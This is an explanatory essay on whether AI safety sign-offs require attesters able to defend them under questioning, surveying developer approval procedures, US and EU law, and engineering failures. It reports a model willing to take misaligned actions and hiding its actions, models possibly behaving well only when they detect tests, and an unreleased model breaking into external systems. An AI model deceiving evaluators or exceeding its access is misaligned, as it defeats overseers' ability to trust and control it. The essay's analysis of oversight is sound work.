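# Should AI safety sign-offs require attesters who can defend them under questioning?

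## What is an AI safety sign-off, and who gives it?

An AI safety sign-off is a recorded approval in which a named person or body states that a safety document is sound, or that an AI model may go ahead. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, require these approvals before they release a model to the public and, increasingly, before their own staff use it widely. The attester is the person who gives the approval and is answerable for it.

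The documents behind these approvals are long and technical, and a single one may draw on microbiology, computer security, statistics and the study of how models behave when they detect a test. The attester is often a senior manager who ran none of the tests. It is therefore unclear whether the approval gives assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim is true, or only shows that the company followed a procedure. An outsider can check a sign-off by documentary review, which means reading the report and its records, or by questioning, which means asking the attester or the staff who did the work to explain and justify it, then following up on their answers. Engineers, auditors and courts have all had to decide how much of each they want. For AI, the answer depends first on what the attester is signing.

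### The documents

The most basic document is the evaluation report, which describes the tests run on a model, their results and what the testers conclude from them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote an internal one in 2024 called the Capability Report. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, the company admitted that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). A score from a test without these techniques can be accurate and still understate what the model can do, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large understatement was low. It also admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Anyone could have found the delay by checking the dates in the report, but noticing the missing techniques required knowing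 how such tests should be run.

A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that the model did not, but noted in the system card that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

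A safety case goes further than a card by making a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early example close to this form, argued that the company's models of summer 2025 carried a very low, though not negligible, risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Four authors and two internal reviewers put their names to the work. Anthropic published the full text, *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), with some passages blacked out, but let its technical staff and METR, an independent evaluator, read them.

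The pilot grew into the risk report, Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for one every three to six months, whether or not a new model is coming out. Risk reports overlap heavily with system cards, but they must also judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and in April it wrote a similar document for one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

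### Three things a signer may mean

The April document shows what such an approval could amount to. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had observed the model being willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing. It then concluded that this did not imply a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions, and rated the overall risk very low.

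Somebody who signs such a document may be vouching for its accuracy, that is, that the tests ran as described, staff copied the numbers correctly, and the safeguards in the text were switched on. Checking this takes persistence and access to records, but not much theory. Mistakes can still be serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. An attester who signed a statement during those months that the classifiers covered all use would have vouched for something false, however good the reasoning built on it.

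A signer may instead be vouching for the judgement that leads from "we saw the model do this" to "the risk is very low". Even perfect records are not enough to justify that judgement. To vouch for it, the signer needs to know how hard the testers looked, what kinds of bad behaviour the tests would have missed, and why the behaviour they did find is not part of a worse problem.

The signer may instead be accepting responsibility for the decision, including the blame if it turns out badly. This requires no technical knowledge. A chief executive who cannot follow any of the tables in the report can still take responsibility for the release, and is arguably the only person who can, because nobody else has the power to stop it. Only some signatures of this kind have legal consequences.

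Readers can easily confuse these meanings. When the head of the company approves a report, a reader may take the approval as a considered opinion on the evidence, when the signer meant something closer to "I have heard my experts and I accept the consequences". A signer can honestly give either kind of approval, but only an opinion on the evidence gives the reader a reason to think the report is right.

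### When a signature is evidence

A signature is evidence that a safety document is sound only to the extent that the signer would have refused to sign an unsound one. Suppose an approver receives a hundred documents, of which eighty are sound and twenty have a serious flaw. If the approver signs them all, a reader should be 80 percent confident that a signed document is sound, the same as without the signature. If the approver rejects fifteen of the flawed documents and signs the rest, eighty of the eighty-five signed documents are sound, and the reader's confidence can rise to about 94 percent.

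Strictness helps only if the refusals fall on flawed documents, which requires somebody who can recognise a flaw. Suppose 80 of 100 documents are sound and an approver sends back 10 at random. On average, the approver signs 72 sound documents and 18 flawed ones, so 80 percent of the signed documents are sound, the same share as if the approver had signed all 100.

An executive who approves by following honest and competent advisers gives a signature about as informative as theirs would be. Large organisations normally work this way, and there is nothing wrong with it. But the executive's name then adds little evidence of its own, and a reader who wanted to know whether the reasoning holds would do better to talk to the advisers. The executive may still improve the work, because drafters who expect hard questions from above probably write better drafts, which raises the eighty before the executive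 sees them. This works only while the drafters believe that a weak draft would be sent back.

People outside the company have little evidence here, since they mostly see the documents that passed. Some large decisions to hold back are public, however. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal testing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Both companies gave something up by waiting, but these were decisions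 about containment and pace, and an outsider cannot infer from them how either company handles a poorly argued report submitted for approval.

### Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on a page last updated on 2 December. A risk report goes through these steps.

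1. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the comments. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they decide on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
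4. After approving the report, they send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who hold no shares in the company and choose part of its board.

Ordinarily, the board and the Trust learn of an approval after two people have given it. They have to approve the report themselves only if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's own models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar dangers. Anthropic probably asks more people to agree in that case because any company in a race could use the argument to excuse almost anything.

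The approvers' judgement also matters more than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. An approver could treat part of the job as a checklist. For its industry-wide standard, the February 2026 version replaced those levels with the demand that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Under the steps above, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an argument is strong.

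Anthropic's policy identifies both approvers, the chief executive and the officer, by office. The chief executive is publicly known, but the policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". It sets no technical qualifications for either of them, or for the directors and trustees. External reviewers, by contrast, must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well because it believes it is in training. It is odd that Anthropic requires more demonstrable knowledge from the outsiders who comment on a report than from the insiders who approve it. The current approvers may well have that knowledge, but a reader cannot tell from the policy, and their successors might not have it.

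The policy lets many people read the final report but gives few of them a role in questioning the approvers. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with very few. They can object, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, with protection against retaliation and a quarterly summary to the board. This helps check the report's accuracy, because someone among 200 colleagues is likely to know if a safeguard was switched off. But the approvers do not have to explain themselves to these readers, and a junior engineer who finds the central argument unconvincing has to decide whether that counts as a breach.

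External reviewers could question the people who sign off. Anthropic requires external review when a report both covers models able to automate AI research and has a public version that omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. In other cases Anthropic describes external review as a practice it is working towards. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, which is usually after the approval. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It mentions questions in only one sentence, where it expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions" from the reviewers. It does not say that the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer will answer them.

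About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this check covers procedural compliance, not substance, so an approver who signed on time without reading anything would pass.

In late 2026 Anthropic began to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include them. Embedded evaluators can ask a colleague what a number means, which a reader of the finished report cannot. US Representative Greg Casar, who lacks such access, led a written demand in August for information about security incidents at Anthropic. A follow-up letter from his office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether it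 could now affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. Both questions are about accuracy, and records can settle them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at "Critical" it requires such safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what level and type of safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

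The advisory group has the technical knowledge, and OpenAI calls its recommendations "expert". The leaders who make the decision can overrule the group, and OpenAI identifies them by position without setting a test of what they must understand. A board committee with oversight can presumably ask them to account for a decision, which has some value, but directors usually can't question them closely about test design. No step requires the leaders to explain the evidence to anyone outside the company.

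OpenAI has been rebuilding these rules. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, models in internal use. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation. By August, eWeek reported, the company was calling its rulebook outdated and rewriting it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. This gives the company more than one chance to refuse, the first before most employees have started to depend on the model. A safety case also has to state which evidence is supposed to support which claim, so a questioner can question specific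 links between them.

Google DeepMind has used safety cases for longer. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the developers write a safety case, and the model can be released externally only after a body called the "appropriate corporate governance function" has found the case adequate. The same rule applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework names no individual approver, and it doesn't require the body's members to have technical qualifications or to take questions on the decision. An outsider would have more trouble working out whom to ask at Google DeepMind than at the other two companies.

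### How much one approval can cover

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives an idea of what an attester may have to vouch for. It came out on 14 August and covers the company's models as of 15 July, a gap of 30 days, the most the policy allows. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covers, among other things, an unreleased model more capable than any Anthropic had put on sale. Under the ordinary procedure, two people had to approve the report.

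The report covers three dangers that call for different kinds of expertise: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, describes the misalignment part as a formalised model and the other two as less formal. An approver therefore has to judge one structured argument, two looser ones, and whether the benefits are worth the risks. A chief executive has as good a claim to an opinion on that last question as any scientist.

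The misalignment part alone of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes up more than sixty pages. It makes eight main claims, two of which are split into four smaller claims each. Some concern the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the company's defences, and are supported by an appendix on the monitoring of internal use, the review of code changes and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One claim is that the list of dangers considered is sufficient. The part also includes Claude's review of the assessment. METR published an outside review of this part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was based solely on the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

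Anthropic rated this danger "low", up from "very low" in February. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by how much the company had disclosed, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers have to make that assumption about the report's accuracy, but they can more easily inspect the reasoning behind the rating. One step in that reasoning shows what understanding the report would involve.

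The third main claim is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four lines of evidence, each of which supports a weaker conclusion on its own. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" from experience with earlier models, and also from the alignment assessment, a battery of tests of the models' behaviour and inclinations. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" from experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and from a look at how it trained these particular models.

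That can be good reasoning. If one line of evidence cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of four, and a second independently does the same, together they cut the odds by a factor of sixteen. But if both could fail for the same reason, the second adds much less. Anthropic lists one such reason among the report's limitations, which is that models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, the alignment assessment would be unreliable. If an earlier model had done the same, part of the reassuring experience with its predecessors would be unreliable too. Whether the verdict of "very unlikely" holds therefore depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. A signature doesn't show whether the approver has thought about this or relied on the summary, but only an approver who had thought about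 it could say which lines of evidence would still hold if the models had recognised every test, and roughly how much the verdict would change.

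## What does the law ask of the person who signs?

The AI safety laws of California, New York and the European Union place their duties on the company, which must publish or report certain documents, avoid false statements, and pay a fine if it fails to comply. They do not require an approver to be able to defend the risk assessment under questioning. They also do not require a particular person to sign it, though California came close to requiring that in 2024.

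### California

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

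The law does not require anyone to sign any of this. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer could meet that requirement with an expert approver who has to defend each decision before a panel, or with a two-sentence description of a committee. A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so it would have to question its approvers only if its framework said it would.

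This gives developers a reason to promise little. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) relays policy lawyer Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

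OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's act and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for the European code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. The framework names no individual as responsible, and the legal department runs the process for updating it. For details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, it refers readers to an appendix of the company's Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether skipping a step in that appendix would count as breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, which California enforces.

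The provision of SB 53 most relevant to a sign-off bars a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer that violates the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

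The ban works better against errors of fact than errors of judgement. If a developer wrongly stated that its bioweapon filters covered all traffic, the state could prove the error from the company's logs. The state would find it much harder to prove that "the overall risk is very low" was false, at least before a disaster. The developer could also point to the experts who agreed.

Ignorance is only a partial defence under this wording. An executive who believed the report was true acted in good faith, but the statement must also have been reasonable, and a court might well ask what the company did to check it. The act does not specify whose good faith counts when a scientist drafts a claim, a manager shortens it and the chief executive approves it.

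SB 53 does not give any authority the power to question the approver. If the Attorney General sued, the state's lawyers could take sworn testimony under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, but by then the model might have been in use for months. The state could hear sooner from employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, because the act protects them if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. They may understand the evidence better than the approver. But the state cannot use this channel to ask about a particular report, because an employee must choose to come forward.

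Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), written a month before the bill became law, listed a duty to keep audit reports for five years and a rule on auditor integrity. Neither is in the enacted text. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators also added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

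### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act follows SB 53 closely, and its ban on false statements has almost the same wording.

The original act forbade developers to make false or misleading statements only if they did so "knowingly", as the National Law Review reported. That would have favoured signers who did not understand the evidence, because they could not knowingly misstate it. The amendment dropped "knowingly" and adopted California's exemption for statements that are both honest and reasonable, so honest ignorance is no longer a sufficient defence. But legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost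 a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York will also require developers to name contacts, which California does not. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement identifies a first, second and third contact, and the point of contact is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies, not necessarily for answering them. A developer could name three lawyers, because the act does not require the contacts to have approved anything or to understand the tests.

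The office can adopt regulations to implement the act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Requiring developers to answer written questions about a risk assessment would probably fit that wording, though requiring the approver to appear in person would be harder to justify under it.

### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

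Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company that signs must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, meaning a model capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The report must contain much more reasoning than California requires in its summaries. The developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and set out the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". For Anthropic's August report, such a condition might be that the models had recognised every test. Somebody at the company must therefore have thought about what the conclusion depends on, although a drafting team could do this for an approver who never reads what they wrote.

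The AI Office can check some of the work behind the report. It receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and must supply more if asked. An official who reads them may notice that a test was too easy, or that the model stopped early because its instructions were poor.

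The Code also commits developers to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, and to give the people responsible appropriate resources. But the Model Report does not have to include an approver's signature. A developer that uses an outside evaluator must explain its choice using qualification criteria, but it does not have to explain why its approver was fit to approve. Anthropic's policy has the same gap.

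The European Commission has stronger powers to investigate than either state has under its act. Its *Article 91* page sets out the power to request a developer's documentation and any further information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Before it sends a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This is the closest any of the laws comes to questioning, since officials can presumably follow up on an answer that does not satisfy them. But the dialogue is with the company, which can presumably choose who speaks for it, so an official who asks why the chief executive found the evidence convincing might get the answer from a lawyer.

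Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the weights and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Such an evaluation is a good way to find out whether a claim about the model is true, but it is less useful for finding out whether the approver had good grounds to believe the claim when approving the release.

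If the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the developer may respond in writing and has at least 21 days to do so. Its response must be "correct, complete and not misleading". The people submitting it must prove that they are authorised to act for the company, but they do not have to show that they understand the response.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, even if only through negligence. A large developer thus has a strong financial reason to have somebody competent check its answers.

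### The signature California nearly required

An earlier Californian bill would have put an individual's signature on the record. The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024 after rewriting its certification clauses several times.

The California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024 required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a model having a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to create a weapon of mass destruction. If it could, it had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury, even though nobody had yet trained or tested the model. If it could not, it had to send a new state agency a yearly certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A later Senate version put this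 yearly certification under penalty of perjury too.

After changes in the Assembly, the California Legislature's text of 3 July required every developer of a covered model to file the yearly certification. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign it under penalty of perjury. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, what materials they had reviewed, what testing supported the certification and which third parties they had relied on.

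The auditor's role also changed. Amendments described by the California State Assembly added outside audits from 2028. An early version required a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor, but the July text required a full report instead, with the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. A reader learns more from a report with reasons than from a certificate. The auditor also had to assess in the report whether the company had given the senior staff responsible for compliance the power to do their job.

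In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the penalty of perjury. Calvin, writing as counsel for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that certifications became "statements of compliance" and would go to the Attorney General. The amended bill kept the officer's signature, the description of what the officer had reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature. Audits would now start in 2026 under binding state rules, with civil penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important.

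Wiener replaced the perjury clause with civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government after critics argued that developers could go to prison for honest mistakes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, promoted the idea that a developer could be jailed simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings considered this wrong, because perjury in California requires wilfully presenting information as true while knowing it to be false. Prosecutors seldom bring the charge and win even less often. Other critics argued more convincingly that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company for political reasons. Brookings thought the switch to civil liability might make little difference.

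The difference would have been smaller still for an officer who did not understand the evidence. Perjury requires knowing that the statement is false, so an officer who signed in honest confusion would have had little to fear. The officer most at risk would have been one who understood the tests and lied about them. The description of the officer's review would have revealed more about a case of confusion. If an officer reported reading a twelve-page summary and relying on the head of safety, the Attorney General would know how much weight to give the signature and whom to ask next.

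Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. SB 53, enacted exactly a year later, requires neither an officer's statement nor an audit. California still uses sworn certification for cybersecurity audits, however. In the declaration that businesses submit, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *7124(d)(4)*, the signer swears under penalty of perjury that the information is true and that the business has not tried to influence the auditor.

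### Federal bills and listed companies

Congress could replace much of this state law, either through the Frontier Act or through a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Calvin objected that it also seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. This dispute is about who may regulate and when, rather than certification, audits or interviews, but its outcome matters to attesters because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. If Congress displaced the state bans on false statements without enacting similar ones, a developer would have less reason to check what its approvers sign. In the meantime, a member of Congress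 can send a company questions by letter, as Casar did, but cannot single-handedly compel it to answer.

Securities law may require personal signatures from the leaders of AI companies sooner. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the registration statement required before a company can sell shares to the American public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the chief executive, the senior finance and accounting officers and a majority of the directors must sign the statement. Investors can sue them personally if it contains a material falsehood. Their main defence is that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe what they signed. Once the shares are listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these rules,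 can also compel them to testify under oath.

These are the kinds of duty that the AI laws leave out, but they exist to protect investors and cover safety only where it affects the value of the shares. If a company repeats a claim from its risk report in its annual report, the officers' certification covers that claim but not the rest of the risk report. The people who must sign are also poorly matched to the task of vouching for safety. A chief financial officer may never have read a model evaluation, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve the risk report, need not sign the financial filings.

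The AI laws and the vetoed bill compare as follows.

| Law | Who signs or is named | What that person must know | If a statement is false | Power to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Nobody | No requirement | Large developer pays up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was honest and reasonable | None in the act |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Three contacts, who need not have approved anything | No requirement | Large developer pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, with the same exemption | Office can send inquiries to the point of contact |
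| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No signature on the Model Report; company allocates responsibility | No test for the approver in the Model Report | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for intentional or negligent breaches | Structured dialogue, information requests, access to the model |
| SB 1047 as passed, vetoed | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer; lead auditor | No test, but the officer must describe what he or she reviewed | Existing civil liability for false documents; penalties for auditors | Attorney General can obtain unredacted protocol and audit report |

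## What has happened when signers did not understand what they signed?

Engineers, military officials and witnesses in criminal trials have signed documents they did not understand or had not checked. Some later had to explain themselves under oath or to an official inquiry. In several of these cases, someone had asked about the fault early enough to act on it but accepted a bad answer.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

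On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. Jack Gillum's professional seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer who worked under him. Missouri's licensing board brought a case against both men and their firm, G.C.E. International, and revoked all three licences after 27 days of hearings. Judge Smith (1988) upheld the revocations on appeal in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*.

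The walkways failed at the connections between their beams and the steel rods that held them up. In the original design, each rod ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. Each walkway hung directly from the rods, so the fourth-floor connections carried only the fourth-floor walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods, one from the ceiling to the fourth floor and another from the fourth floor to the second. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, and the fourth-floor connections had to carry both.

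The National Bureau of Standards investigated the collapse and published its findings in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982). According to Smith, the Bureau found that the connection as originally designed had 60 percent of the strength the building code required, and the version built had 31 percent. If one connection gave way, the whole walkway would fall.

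Nobody had worked out whether the connections were strong enough. Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design them. But his drawings looked finished and left out the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed Duncan had already designed the connections. Gillum sealed the drawings without reviewing them or making sure that anyone else had. His seal indicated that an engineer took responsibility for the connections, though no engineer had properly checked them.

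Several people asked about the walkways before they fell. A technician at G.C.E. asked about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect testified that he had asked whether the new arrangement was sound and that Duncan had assured him it was. Then the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers reported that they had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof steel.

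These questions failed because the people asking them accepted an assurance. Duncan later testified that he had made one of the necessary calculations, but it was not in the firm's records, and the commission that heard the case found that he had never made some of the others. If the architect had asked to see the calculations, Duncan would have had to do them or admit that they did not exist. That request would very probably have revealed that the connection had less than a third of the required strength.

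At the hearing, a lawyer asked Gillum whether his seal made him responsible for the fabricator's drawings. He said it did not, because he had no authority over the people who prepared them. But under Missouri law, the seal made him responsible for the entire engineering project unless he disclaimed parts of it in writing, which he had not done. Nobody can properly vouch for work they have no power to direct or check, but that was a reason for Gillum to limit what he signed for at the time. An AI executive who relies on an outside evaluator's tests can also limit what they sign for.

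The judgment also covers signers who are merely ignorant, to whom the perjury clause in California's vetoed bill would hardly have applied. The commission found that when Duncan told the architects the new arrangement was safe, he either knew this was false or did not know whether it was true. The court held that he deserved discipline in either case. It added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had breached their duty when their design went into the building.

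### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the loss "a pure technical failure" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

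The fire risk dated from about 1969, when the manufacturer fitted the hot pipe, and changes in about 1979 and 1989 increased it. British regulations required a safety case for military aircraft from 2002, and work on the Nimrod's had started in 2001. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of his review, Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

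BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The hazard involving the hot pipe, H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open.

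The ministry's team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the wing commander who signed off the safety case later rose to air commodore.

A review of the documents could have caught a good part of this, since anyone who read the reports carefully would probably have seen that much of the analysis was missing. Questioning would have been quicker. Someone with no knowledge of fuel systems could have asked how many hazards were still open, and BAE would have had to give the number or lie. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

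It is less certain that questioning would have corrected the rating of H73. Somebody would have had to ask why a hot pipe near escaping fuel was tolerable, and then reject the answer that the Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years. Nearly everyone involved believed that answer, so a questioner from inside the project might well have accepted it too.

The questioner needs some expertise too, as the coroner's inquest shows. Haddon-Cave found that the inquest had produced little factual evidence of value. The coroner had recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were done, but Haddon-Cave thought this recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test for whether somebody has reduced a risk far enough.

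BAE responded to the review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some uncertainty was real, because most of the wreckage had disappeared and Haddon-Cave could only rank three possible sources of the fuel. But he had no doubt about what ignited it, and the hazards were open whichever source was correct.

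### Safety cases as paperwork

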